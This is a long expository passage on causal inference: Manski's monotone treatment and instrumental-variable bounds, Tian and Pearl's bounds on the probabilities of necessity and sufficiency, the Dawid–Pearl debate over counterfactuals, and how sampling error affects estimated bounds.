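Manski and Pepper (2008), in *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables*, define monotone treatment selection as the assumption that people who choose the treatment would do at least as well, on average, as people who don't, whether both groups were treated or both went without. In the running example, 70% of takers recovered on the drug, so at most 70% of the others would have recovered on it. Of the others, 30% recovered without the drug, so at least 30% of takers would have recovered without it. The average effect is therefore at most 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which is the observed difference in recovery rates.

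| Assumptions added to the records | Average effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.30 to 0.70 |
| Monotone treatment response | 0 to 0.70 |
| Monotone treatment selection | −0.30 to 0.40 |
| Response and selection together | 0 to 0.40 |
| Exogeneity (no confounding) | 0.40 |

The trial's answer of 0.2 lies inside every interval in the table, but it is half the single value that exogeneity gives.

Suppose a researcher who had only the records assumed the opposite direction of selection, that doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients. The inequality would reverse, the raw gap would become the lower limit, and the interval would be 0.40 to 0.70. This is the narrowest interval so far, but it excludes the true value, and the researcher could not detect the mistake from the records.

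Richardson and colleagues illustrate the same assumption with hypothetical data on 2,000 HIV patients, of whom 1,400 chose to take the drug AZT and 600 did not. In each group, 500 died. Without assumptions, the effect of AZT on the probability of death is between −0.70 and 0.30. If the patients who took AZT were sicker on average, the upper limit falls to −0.48, which means that AZT reduces deaths by at least 48 per 100 patients. If they were healthier, perhaps because they had better doctors, the interval is −0.48 to 0.30 and AZT might do harm. Whether we can conclude that AZT helps therefore depends on which group was sicker, and we can't determine that from the death counts.

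### Instrumental variables

Researchers can also narrow the interval by comparing groups of people who respond alike but were treated differently. An instrumental variable is a characteristic that sorts people into such groups. Manski's example is the clinician who treats the patient. Suppose clinicians A, B and C prescribe a treatment at different rates, and the records of each one give a separate no-assumption interval for the probability of surviving on it:

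- Clinician A: 0.4 to 0.7
- Clinician B: 0.2 to 0.6
- Clinician C: 0.5 to 1

If the three clinicians see similar patients, a single survival probability must lie in all three intervals, which puts it between 0.5 and 0.6. Clinician A's interval is the narrowest but does not tighten this range, while clinician C's is the widest and sets the lower limit. If the three intervals had no value in common, the patients could not all be alike. Records can therefore be enough to refute an instrumental variable assumption without a trial.

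The clinicians' patients may not be similar, because sick people often seek out particular doctors. Manski and Pepper weaken the assumption from equality to a ranking, and call the characteristic a monotone instrumental variable. Suppose we assume only that B's patients would do at least as well as A's on the treatment, and C's at least as well as B's. Then the survival probability for A's patients cannot exceed B's upper limit of 0.6, and the probability for B's cannot fall below A's lower limit of 0.4. Both intervals become 0.4 to 0.6, and C's does not change. If each clinician has the same number of patients, the overall survival probability is between 0.37 and 0.77 with no assumption, between 0.43 and 0.73 with the ranking, and between 0.5 and 0.6 with equality.

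Assuming a ranking may narrow the bounds very little on real data. *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, by Manski and Pepper, used survey data on white American men to study how much extra schooling raises wages. In this work from the 1990s, they assumed that men with higher aptitude test scores would earn at least as much, on average, as men with lower scores and the same schooling. This assumption alone barely narrowed the bounds. The bounds became fairly tight when they also assumed that schooling never lowers anyone's wage and that people who get more schooling would have earned at least as much as others anyway. Those two assumptions together give finite bounds even though wages have no natural ceiling.

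Manski and Pepper also warn against confusing two meanings of "the clinician makes no difference." It could mean that the three clinicians' patients would respond alike on average, or that any given patient would fare the same whoever treated them. The second may be true even if the sickest patients all go to clinician A, in which case the clinician is no use as an instrument. Manski and Pepper say they can't know how often researchers have assumed one while having the other in mind.

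### Back to the probability of necessity

Monotonicity does much more for the probabilities of causation than for the average effect. The previous section had eight unknown shares and six equations. If the drug harms nobody, both harmed groups are empty, which leaves six unknowns, and the only solution is the no-harm population. Tian and Pearl give the general formulas:

- PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x')
- PN = (P(y) − P(y_x')) / P(x, y)
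- PS = (P(y_x) − P(y)) / P(x', y')

In the running example, if we assume the treatment harms nobody, PNS is 0.2, and PN and PS are both 0.286. Each value is the lower end of the interval that the data allow without that assumption. The trial fixes the number of people helped minus the number harmed, so the number helped is smallest when nobody is harmed.

The formula for PN needs both the records and the trial. With only one of them, monotonicity leaves PN anywhere between 0 and 1. Manski's selection assumption can partly make up for a missing trial. If at least 30% of takers would have recovered without the drug, and the drug harms nobody, then the drug caused at most 40 of every 70 recoveries among takers, so PN is at most 0.571.

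Exogeneity works differently. It says that who gets treated is unrelated to how they would respond, so the recovery rate among the treated, P(y | x), equals the trial rate P(y_x), and likewise for the untreated. Tian and Pearl show that PNS then lies between

max{0, P(y | x) − P(y | x')} and min{P(y | x), P(y' | x')}.

Dividing both limits by P(y | x) gives the bounds on PN. Without confounding, when treatment raises the rate, the lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, the rate among the treated divided by the rate among the untreated. This lower bound is the excess risk ratio, which was 12.5% in the drug lawsuit, and it equals PN if monotonicity also holds. Tian and Pearl complain that epidemiologists give the ratio names such as "attributable fraction" and rarely state the assumptions that would justify them.

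The next table gives PN in the running example for each combination of data and assumptions.

| Assumptions | Records alone | Trial alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.286 to 0.714 |
| Monotonicity | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.286 |
| Exogeneity | 0.571 to 1 | 0.333 to 1 | contradiction |
| Monotonicity and exogeneity | 0.571 | 0.333 | contradiction |

An analyst with the records and both assumptions would report a PN of 0.571, and one with the trial and the same assumptions would report 0.333. With monotonicity and all the data, PN is 0.286. Tian and Pearl's correction for confounding explains the difference between 0.571 and 0.286. It adds (P(y | x') − P(y_x')) / P(x, y) to the excess risk ratio, which here is (0.30 − 0.40) / 0.35 = −0.286. Confounding shifts the untreated recovery rate by only 10 points, but dividing by 0.35 makes the error in PN almost 29 points.

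Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when the relative risk is above 2. Without confounding, this rule is cautious, because a relative risk above 2 guarantees that PN is above one half, and PN can also be above one half when the relative risk is lower. With confounding, a relative risk above 2 no longer guarantees this. If the outcome in the running example were an injury, the relative risk would be 2.33 in the records and 1.5 in the trial, so the verdict would depend on which study the court used. Combining the two studies puts PN between 0.286 and 0.714, which doesn't settle the case for either side.

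### Which assumptions can data contradict?

Records alone cannot contradict exogeneity, monotonicity or monotone treatment selection, because all three concern outcomes that nobody observed. Adding trial data makes it possible to refute them, if both studies sampled the same population.

Exogeneity fails in the running example. Among patients who chose the drug, 70% recovered, compared with 60% in the trial's treated arm. If choosing the drug were unrelated to how patients respond, these rates would be equal.

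Even if the data pass this test, takers and decliners may differ in how they respond to the drug, because the test checks each potential outcome separately. Suppose the drug helps half of the people who choose it and harms the other half, but makes no difference to the people who decline it, half of whom recover. In both groups, 50% would recover with the drug and 50% without it, so the test finds no confounding, although the groups share no response types. Tian and Pearl use the term strong exogeneity for the more demanding condition that each of the four response types is as common among takers as among decliners. Strong exogeneity does not narrow the bounds, but it ties the three probabilities together, so that PN = PNS / P(y | x). If half of the people in the example take the drug, this formula gives 0.5, while the true PN is 1.

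The trial and the records together can also determine whether monotone treatment selection holds. It does here, since the subtraction in the previous section showed that takers do better than decliners both with the drug (70% against 50%) and without it (50% against 30%).

Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If the drug never harms anyone, the recovery rate in a population where some people take it must lie between the rate with nobody on the drug and the rate with everybody on it. The running example passes this test, because the overall recovery rate in the records is 50% and the trial's rates are 40% and 60%. But a drug that harms people can also pass, since the mixed population, in which the drug harms 20%, produces the same figures. The data are consistent with a harmed share as high as 30%.

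Other examples fail the test. In Li and Pearl's vaccine example, only 20% of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated avoided infection, compared with 48% even in the trial's unvaccinated arm. If both studies sampled the same population, the vaccine must harm at least 28% of people. Tian and Pearl point out that someone who is sure the treatment cannot harm should instead conclude that the two studies sampled different populations. That seems the better explanation for a vaccine.

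If a treatment helps on average, records raise the lower bound on PNS only when the test of the no-harm assumption fails. So an examiner cannot both use records to raise that bound and assume that the treatment never harms.

When no trial exists, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to find how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and others. Cornfield's group argued that a hidden factor could fully explain the link between smoking and lung cancer only if it was at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was.

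In the AZT example, the raw difference in death rates is 48 points in favour of the drug. Suppose that some hidden trait makes patients more likely to die, by the same amount whether or not they take AZT, and that patients who declined AZT had it more often. The bias is the increase in risk multiplied by the difference in how common the trait is between the two groups. If the trait raised the risk of death by 70 points, it would have to be about 68 points more common among those who declined AZT to cancel the whole benefit. Richardson and colleagues think experts might find that implausible, which would support the claim that AZT works. Experts still have to judge what is plausible, because the data contain no information about the hidden trait.

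### Covariates and partly known diagrams

Covariates are additional data about each person, such as age or the stage of a disease, rather than assumptions. They don't narrow Manski's no-assumption interval for the average effect when the outcome is yes-or-no, although Richardson and colleagues say that they generally narrow the bounds on a treatment effect. Within each age group the interval still has width 1, and averaging over the groups gives back the interval for the whole population. In this case covariates help only by making other assumptions easier to believe. For example, it may be reasonable to assume that people of the same age and health chose the treatment more or less at random, even if people in general did not.

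Covariates can directly narrow the bounds on the probabilities of causation, as in the ancestry example of Mueller and colleagues. Kuroki and Cai (2012) show this in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* with a registry of 192 women with breast cancer. The treatment is the tumour's receptor level (high or low), the outcome is death, and the covariate is the stage at diagnosis. Kuroki and Cai assume that receptor level is unconfounded among women at the same stage.

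PNS is the share of women who would die with a high receptor level but survive with a low one. It cannot exceed the death rate with a high level or the survival rate with a low level. At the two earlier stages, the death rate with a high level is the smaller of the two (9% and 23%). At stage 3, 60% of women with a high level died but only 14% of women with a low level survived, so the limit is 14%. Averaging each rate over the stages before comparing them gives an upper bound of 0.237, which is the average death rate with a high level. Taking the smaller rate at each stage and then averaging gives 0.168. The upper bound on PN falls from 1 to 0.778. Both lower bounds remain zero, so the data still don't show that a high receptor level ever caused a death.

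A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and each missing arrow is an assumption that there is no direct effect. Earlier methods for using diagrams to narrow the bounds typically needed the complete diagram. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, need only part of it, and add whatever is known as further constraints to the linear programme. For example, a researcher may know that neither age nor smoking is a result of the treatment, and have one table of results by age and another by smoking, but no table that combines the two.

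Xie and Li tested this on 1,000 randomly generated cases for each number of covariates. With one covariate, the average width of the PNS interval fell from 0.214 under Tian and Pearl's formulas to 0.162. With six covariates, it fell from 0.397 to 0.317, and the interval became narrower in 996 of the 1,000 cases. Most of that gain came from the single most useful covariate, which alone reduced the width to 0.325. In separate simulations, using one confounder reduced the average width from 0.283 to 0.242. Adding a mediator, a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome (such as blood pressure for a heart drug), reduced it further to 0.231.

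The mediator also makes the calculation harder. Its constraints involve products of unknown shares, so the problem is no longer linear, and Xie and Li warn that a solver may stop at a local optimum. If the solver stops before it reaches the true maximum, the interval is too narrow, and the grader could mark a possible answer as impossible. For a grader, this is worse than loose bounds.

### The law of decreasing credibility

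Each step so far has narrowed the interval by making a stronger assumption. Stronger assumptions also make the conclusions less believable, and Manski named this the law of decreasing credibility in 2003. An interval based on no assumptions about choice or response is the most credible and often the least informative. Assuming exogeneity gives a single number for the average effect, but in the running example that number is wrong.

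Manski admits that the law gives no way to measure credibility. He found that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". The law also doesn't always rank assumptions. For example, neither monotone treatment response nor monotone treatment selection implies the other. Whether it is safer to assume that a drug never harms or that healthier patients tend to choose it depends on the drug and the patients, and has to be judged from medical knowledge. A question about PN is therefore incomplete until it states which assumptions the answer may use.

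Manski's name for reporting exact results that the evidence does not support is incredible certitude. He lists six forms of it:

- conventional certitude, where people generally accept a prediction as true although it may not be;
- dueling certitudes, where researchers make contradictory predictions from different assumptions;
- conflating science and advocacy, where the researcher chooses assumptions to reach a conclusion fixed in advance;
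- wishful extrapolation, which relies on untenable assumptions to extend a result;
- illogical certitude, which rests on errors of logic;
- media overreach, where the press reports findings too early or exaggerates them.

The two analysts who report PNs of 0.571 and 0.333 are an example of dueling certitudes. They make the same assumptions and differ only in which study they apply them to.

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) uses the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed American laws, as its main example of conventional certitude. In 2017 the office predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure for each bill.

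Some scientists justify a single answer by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. In the running example, someone might therefore prefer the no-harm population, where the drug helps 20% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Manski knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he finds the word "simple" too vague to settle the choice. A drug with mixed effects does not seem less likely just because its effects take longer to describe.

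### Are honest bounds too wide to use?

People have complained about the width of such intervals for a long time. In 1954, the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues suggested that survey researchers calculate the largest error that missing answers could cause, but by 1977 Cochran considered the resulting figures too large to be useful. When Manski presented some of his early bounds at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that a client needs a single number and a consultant can't give them a range. A former director of the Congressional Budget Office later told Manski that Congress would be very unhappy with estimates that admitted uncertainty.

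Manski replies that a wide interval accurately reflects how little the data and the credible assumptions establish, and that researchers should acknowledge this. He also thinks such intervals are useful in practice, because people who disagree about stronger assumptions can still agree on one that does not use them, and then see exactly which assumption they disagree about. In the AZT example, two doctors could accept the interval from −0.70 to 0.30 and argue about whether the patients who took the drug were sicker.

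Manski considers three defences of false precision. The first is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds the evidence for this weak, since people vary a great deal in how they deal with uncertainty. The second is that a single number makes decisions easier, which he accepts, although the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong. The third is that a shared convention helps people coordinate. He concludes that these arguments have force in a few limited settings at most.

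Some researchers avoid wide intervals by changing the question. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) criticises the popular local average treatment effect for this reason. It is the average effect among people whose treatment would change if the instrumental variable changed. In the clinician example, these are the patients who would get the treatment from one clinician but not from another. Under certain assumptions, data determine this effect exactly. But nobody can tell which patients belong to the group, and a health service deciding whom to treat needs to know about all of its patients. Manski compares the practice to a drunk looking for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. The manufacturer in the drug lawsuit did something similar when it answered a question about Mr. A with the death rate for patients in general.

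Hausman's complaint is strongest against the no-assumption interval for the average effect. That interval always contains zero, so a client cannot learn from it whether a treatment works, and Manski's reply doesn't change that. But Manski never proposed stopping at that interval, and a later section describes rules for choosing sensibly between options when a client has only an interval. The complaint is much weaker against the bounds on PN that combine trial data with records. In the running example, those bounds rule out more than half of the possible values without assuming anything about who took the drug or whether it can do harm.

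## Is there a true value inside the interval?

The trial and the records put PN between 0.286 and 0.714. If every patient has a fixed response type, the true PN lies somewhere in that range and is not yet known. Some statisticians and philosophers doubt that patients have such types, and if they don't, there may be no true value.

### Counting types

*Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) explicitly states the assumption behind the bounds, which is that both potential outcomes exist together, even before a person's treatment has been decided. PNS is then the share of people whom the treatment would help, and it has one true value even though nobody can identify those people. On this view, a grader that accepts every PNS between 0.2 and 0.5 accepts one true answer along with many false ones.

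The statistician Philip Dawid rejected this picture in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). He objected that counterfactual outcomes are by definition unobservable, so nobody can check the assumptions researchers make about them, even when the conclusions depend on those assumptions. For PNS, the assumption that matters is how the two outcomes are related in the same person, which no data could bear on directly. Dawid wanted models that no observation can tell apart to lead to the same conclusions. The no-harm and mixed populations break this rule because they fit the same data but give different values of PN.

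Dawid also called fixed response types fatalistic, because they imply that a patient's reaction is predetermined. He and Stephen Senn repeated this criticism in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), after Mueller and Pearl had revived the debate. They add that a patient's individual effect cannot be observed even after the outcome is known.

Dawid does not dismiss every causal question. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes two kinds, using a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. A woman deciding whether to take Lipitor needs only ordinary probabilities of future events, which good data can estimate. For a woman who took it and developed diabetes, both events are known, and the remaining question is whether the drug caused her diabetes. Dawid and Musio accept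 that this question needs counterfactuals, but they think the answers are partly arbitrary.

### Pearl's replies

Pearl (2000), in *Comment*, one of several responses printed with Dawid's objection, argued that counterfactuals are as empirical as any scientific law. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been had the current been different, and physicists accept this although nobody can run two currents through one resistor at the same moment. The charge of fatalism seems fair if a person's name alone determines how they respond, but less fair if the response depends on everything that could affect it, including the patient's biology, state of mind and what happens after the treatment. A doctor who knew all of this could predict the outcome, so probability would only measure a doctor's ignorance of these factors.

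Pearl also claimed that Dawid's warning defeats itself, because an untestable assumption is harmless if it makes no practical difference and can be tested by its consequences if it does. His example is a headache that went away after an aspirin. Someone who says the aspirin probably cured it is predicting that aspirin will help the same person next time. Researchers could follow people through many headaches and check whether those whom aspirin seemed to help once benefit more than average later, provided the people don't change in the meantime.

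This answer works well for headaches but poorly for Mr. A's death, because the court's verdict has practical consequences even though no later observation can show whether it was correct.

James Robins and Sander Greenland replied that Dawid's approach might be adequate for randomised trials in which everyone takes the assigned treatment. But they thought researchers who rely on observational records or on trials with poor compliance need counterfactuals or something logically equivalent.

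### Chances instead of types

Dawid's doubts are more serious if recovery is partly a matter of chance. Lin (2024), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference*, compares potential outcomes to face-down cards with the results already printed on them. The comparison assumes that no card is blank, so either the patient would be cured if treated or would not be cured if treated. Philosophers call this principle Conditional Excluded Middle, and David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker disagreed about it long before Dawid wrote.

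Lin's reconstruction of Lewis's argument against fixed types starts with a patient who would have a 60% chance of a cure if treated. This patient could fail to be cured, so it is false that the patient *would* be cured. The patient could also be cured, so it is false that the patient would not be cured. A defender of fixed types must either deny that "could fail to be cured" contradicts "would be cured" or deny that the patient ever had a chance other than 0 or 1.

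Lin also considers the reply that fixed types must be real because a Nobel-winning method of causal inference assumes them. Lin rebuilds the method without that assumption and recovers its main results, which concern average effects. The method's success is therefore weak evidence that any patient has a fixed type.

Suppose, then, that every patient has a 0.6 chance of recovery if treated and a 0.4 chance if not. This fits the trial. To get a PNS, we also have to say how a patient's luck with the drug relates to their luck without it. We can represent luck as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and let the patient recover with the drug if the number is below 0.6. There are several ways to continue:

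- **Same luck.** Without the drug, the patient recovers if the same number is below 0.4.
- **Separate luck.** Without the drug, a new number decides, and the patient recovers if it is below 0.4.
- **Opposite luck.** Without the drug, the patient recovers if the original number is above 0.6.

| Link between the outcomes | Recovers either way | Only with the drug (PNS) | Only without it | Neither way | PN |
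|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same luck | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Separate luck | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Opposite luck | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Mixing the rules gives any PNS from 0.2 to 0.6, which is the interval that the trial alone allows. PNS remains undetermined here even though we know every patient's exact chances of recovery with and without the drug. The link between the two outcomes stops mattering only if one of those chances is 0 or 1.

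Pearl's repeated headaches can help distinguish chances from types. If people with these chances take aspirin for one headache and nothing for the next, 36% will recover only on the aspirin occasion. A group in which 36% are of the helped type would give the same result. But if both groups repeat the pair of headaches, everyone of the helped type will show the same pattern again, while only 36% of the people who showed it by chance will. The test still can't reveal how the outcomes with and without aspirin are linked within a single headache, because two headaches involve separate draws of luck. The figure is therefore 36% whichever rule in the table is correct.

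Tian and Pearl recognise the problem. They note that probabilities of causation depend on how causes produce their effects, even without confounding, and cite 1989 work by Robins and Greenland on the probability of causation when an individual's risk is a matter of chance. They also say that using the bounds to plan an action requires the unknown background conditions to stay constant. They consider this reasonable for machines, and approximately true in medicine, because a patient's genes and physique change little between observation and treatment. It is less reasonable in economics, where outside shocks keep occurring, and it fails in quantum mechanics. The assumption may hold less well in medicine than they suggest, because recovery can also depend on what happens after treatment, such as catching an infection on the ward.

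### Should the two outcomes be independent?

One way to end the ambiguity is to adopt separate luck as a rule. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, defends it for models that include every cause of the outcome. If p is the chance of recovery with treatment and q the chance without it, then

PN = 1 − q and PNS = p(1 − q).

A treated patient's recovery gives no information about whether they would have recovered without the drug, so the probability that they would not have is still 1 − q. If the recovery rate is 0.6 with the drug and 0.4 without it, PN is 0.6 and PNS is 0.36.

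Beckers offers this as a compromise. Pearl makes a probabilistic model deterministic by adding an unobserved variable for each person's response type, and Beckers objects that this variable may not stand for anything real. Deterministic physics would not guarantee that it does. For example, a dial with three positions might set a machine's output to 1, 2 or 3, while we record only whether the dial was at 1. If it wasn't, the output could be 2 or 3. No extra variable that can vary freely whatever we recorded would remove this uncertainty, because when the dial is at 1 there is nothing left to vary.

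This shows that coarse descriptions can create chances, but the problem seems less serious for a drug trial, because "had the patient not taken the drug" is usually clear enough. "Had the dial not been at 1" leaves open where the dial would have been.

Beckers finds versions of the independence rule in Robins and Greenland's reply, in recent work by other researchers and even in Dawid's original article, which suggested it for models that include all the relevant causes. An example from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil makes the rule look natural. Someone must play Russian roulette with either a six-chamber or a seven-chamber gun, each loaded with one bullet. If the six-chamber gun kills them, the probability that they would have survived with the other is 6/7 under independence. Under the same-luck rule it is only 1/7, which is hard to believe for two separate guns.

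Other cases suggest the opposite. Suppose you bet on heads and the coin lands tails. Most people would say that you would have won by betting on tails, but if your luck under the two bets were independent, the probability would be one half. Beckers's rule gives the ordinary answer if the model includes the coin toss as a separate cause, because the toss then stays fixed when the bet changes. The rule therefore depends on listing every chance event that the treatment doesn't affect. Nobody can do that for most diseases, and Beckers accepts that the approach is practical only where people can establish that the list is complete.

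The running example shows how much this matters. The records rule out identical chances for everyone, because 70% of the takers recovered and not 60%. If all takers had a 0.7 chance with the drug and a 0.5 chance without it, independence would give a PN of 0.5. But these are averages, and different mixtures of patients could produce them:

- Half of the takers are certain to recover either way. The other half have a 0.4 chance with the drug and none without it. PN is 0.286.
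- Half of the takers are certain to recover with the drug and certain not to without it. The other half have a 0.4 chance with the drug and are certain to recover without it. PN is 0.714.

These are the two ends of the interval we derived from fixed types in the previous sections. So independence doesn't narrow the bounds unless we also know how chances vary from patient to patient.

### A system whose chances we know

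Computer programs are among the few systems whose causes can be listed completely. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, considers language models, which usually pick their output at random according to probabilities they calculate from the prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one prompt with probability 0.6 and to a reworded prompt with probability 0.4. Given that it answered "yes" to the original prompt, what is the probability that it would have answered "no" had it received the reworded one?

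Beckers prefers to run the model on the reworded prompt, which gives a probability of 0.6. Other researchers carry over the random noise from the original run, because they want counterfactual outputs to stay close to the actual one. With only two possible answers, this method is the same-luck rule, which gives 0.33.

The program's random numbers come from a deterministic procedure, so if it starts from the same seed both times, the question has a definite answer, but one that depends on trivial details. A program that draws one number and always checks "yes" first follows the same-luck rule. If it checks the likelier answer first, it follows the opposite-luck rule, and the probability that "yes" would have become "no" is 1. Beckers argues that people who ask about a language model mean the probabilities and not the code that imitates chance. That seems right for most purposes, but it is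 a decision about what the question means, and an engineer tracing a fault might reasonably decide otherwise.

### What the bounds are bounds on

If patients have fixed types, PN has a true but unknown value, and the bounds limit what it can be. In the running example, a PN of 0.5 may be true or false, and more detailed data could in principle show which, though they may never do so.

If recovery is partly chance and nothing in the world links the two outcomes, the interval's width has two sources. One is not knowing how patients' chances vary, which better data can reduce. The other is the choice of a rule for linking the outcomes, since different rules give different answers. If every patient has chances of 0.6 and 0.4, the choice of rule accounts for the whole PNS interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and no covariate could shrink it. Someone who answers 0.36 there and someone who answers 0.2 have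 adopted different conventions, and neither has made a factual mistake. Dawid and Musio similarly conclude that extra structure can reduce the arbitrariness but generally can't remove it.

If we assume independence, the interval again sets limits on an unknown fact, which is now how chances are distributed across patients rather than how many patients belong to each type.

A value outside the bounds is wrong on all of these readings. Any account that assigns probabilities to a patient's two outcomes must reproduce the six figures from the trial and the records, whether it uses types or chances and however it links the outcomes. The linear programme searched every assignment that reproduces those figures. Even someone who thinks the question has no true answer can therefore agree that a PN of 0.9 contradicts the data.

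## How far can bounds computed from samples be trusted?

In the running example, a PN of 0.9 contradicts the data only if the six figures from the trial and the records are exact. Tian and Pearl's formulas treat those figures as known probabilities, but a grader has only estimates from counts of patients. A second sample from the same population would give different counts and therefore different bounds.

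### Width and sampling error

With exact figures, PN lies between 0.286 and 0.714, an interval 0.43 wide. As long as neither bound is at 0 or 1, subtracting the formula for the lower bound from the formula for the upper one gives a width of P(x, y') / P(x, y), the number of treated patients who did not recover divided by the number who did. Here that is 0.15 / 0.35. The trial's results cancel out in the subtraction, so they determine where the interval lies but not how wide it is, and even a very large trial can't narrow it.

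A larger trial reduces sampling error. With 500 people in each arm, the 40% recovery rate in the untreated arm would have a 95% margin of error of 4.3 points. The formulas for both bounds on PN divide this rate by 0.35, so the margin on each bound would be 0.12. The lower and upper bounds could easily come out at 0.16 and 0.59, or at 0.41 and 0.84, because an error in the untreated rate moves both bounds by the same amount in the same direction.

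This calculation treats the records as exact. If they covered only 1,000 patients, the margin on the lower bound would grow to 0.14.

### Imbens and Manski's confidence intervals

In 2004, the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski showed how to account for both sampling error and partial identification in one interval. Their interval is designed to contain the true value in 95% of samples. It can be shorter than one designed to contain the whole range of possible values in 95% of samples.

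To contain the whole range with 95% confidence, the analyst extends each estimated bound outwards by 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error). If the range is wide, 1.645 standard errors are enough to contain the true value. The interval would miss a true value near the lower end only if the estimated lower bound came out too high, because the upper bound is far away, so the analyst can allow the full 5% chance of error on one side.

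If the range is narrow compared with the sampling error, the true value is close to both ends and could fall outside either of them. The multiplier c then has to be larger. It solves

Φ(c + width / s) − Φ(−c) = 0.95,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and s is the larger of the two bounds' standard errors. The multiplier is 1.96 when the width is zero, 1.68 when the width equals one standard error, and 1.645 once the width is more than about two.

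In the running example with 500 people per arm, the standard error is 0.063 and the interval is almost seven times that wide, so the critical value is 1.645. The next table again treats the records as exact.

| People per arm | 95% margin on each bound | 95% interval for the true PN |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.12 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.29 to 0.71 |

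Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 people per arm shortens the interval by 0.14, and increasing it further to an unlimited number shortens the interval by only another 0.07.

### Why estimated bounds are too narrow

Each lower bound is the largest of several expressions, all of which are subject to sampling error. Picking the largest favours expressions that happened to come out too high, so the estimated lower bound is too high on average. The upper bound is the smallest of several expressions, so its estimate is too low on average. These errors narrow the interval, so a grader that uses the estimated bounds will reject some answers that the exact bounds allow.

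The running example is nearly free of this bias, because the largest expression for the lower bound on PNS is 0.2 and the next largest is 0.1. The bias matters when expressions are tied. Imagine a drug that does nothing: half of all patients recover with or without it, and they choose it at random. All four expressions are then exactly 0. In a trial with 500 people per arm and records for 1,000 patients, the estimated differences come out a few points above or below zero, and the largest of the four can never be below zero. The average estimate of the lower bound is 0.022, as if the drug helped at least 2% of people. In about four samples out of five, the estimated lower bound is above 0, and a grader without any tolerance would reject the true answer. (The next section discusses how much tolerance to allow.)

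Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, show that when expressions are tied, the error in the lower bound behaves in large samples like the maximum of several correlated normal variables. The error in the upper bound behaves like the minimum. Each variable averages zero, but the maximum averages more than zero and the minimum less, which causes the inward bias. They warn that the ordinary bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data, fails at ties. They instead add simulated noise to the estimated probabilities and measure how far the bound moves.

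Cheng and colleagues expect exact ties to be rare, and they are for a randomly chosen population. But a drug that does nothing produces a four-way tie, and testers would probably want to include that case.

### One death in the lawsuit

The drug lawsuit shows how unreliable exact formulas can be when applied to real counts. With 14 deaths per 1,000 in the untreated arm, PN was exactly 1, and with 15 it could be anything from 0 to 1. With 13, the formula gives a lower bound of 2, which is impossible for a probability. No population fits both sources in that case, because the death rate is below the lowest that the records allow.

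One death matters this much because the formula divides by P(x, y), which is 0.001 here. A change of one death per 1,000 moves the lower bound by 1.

Suppose the untreated arm had 1,000 patients, its true death rate is 1.4%, and the other figures are exact. If the trial were repeated, there would be exactly 14 deaths in that arm only about 11% of the time. There would be fewer about 46% of the time, in which case the two sources would contradict each other, and more about 43% of the time, in which case PN could be anything. The standard error of the lower bound is 3.7, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, so the only defensible 95% interval is 0 to 1. Estimating the lower bound to within 0.05 would require about 21 million people in the untreated arm.

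The lawsuit still correctly illustrates what exact probabilities imply, but a court would have learned nothing about Mr. A from a trial of this size.

### How many patients are enough?

Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated that 6,147 people in the trial and 6,147 in the records are enough to guarantee a 95% margin of at most 0.05 on the bounds for PNS. They got this number by adding up the largest possible margins of the four terms in the formula's longest expression, P(y_x) − P(y_x') + P(x, y') + P(x', y).

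Cheng and colleagues reduce this to 1,921 of each. They use the delta method, which estimates the error in a formula's result from the errors in its inputs. Errors from separate groups of people partly cancel, so they add the variances (squared standard errors) instead of the margins. They also treat the last two terms as one proportion, since both come from the same records. With m people in the trial, split evenly between the arms, and n in the records, the margin is at most

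1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

Setting m = n and the margin to 0.05 gives 1,921.

Both teams checked their numbers on two invented populations with twenty background traits, for which they could compute the exact bounds. They drew 1,000 samples of each size and compared the estimates with the exact values. With 385 or 1,537 people in each study, Li, Mao and Pearl found that some estimated lower bounds were higher than the true PNS. This no longer happened with 6,147. They still suggest 1,537 for practical use, because the average error fell little with larger samples.

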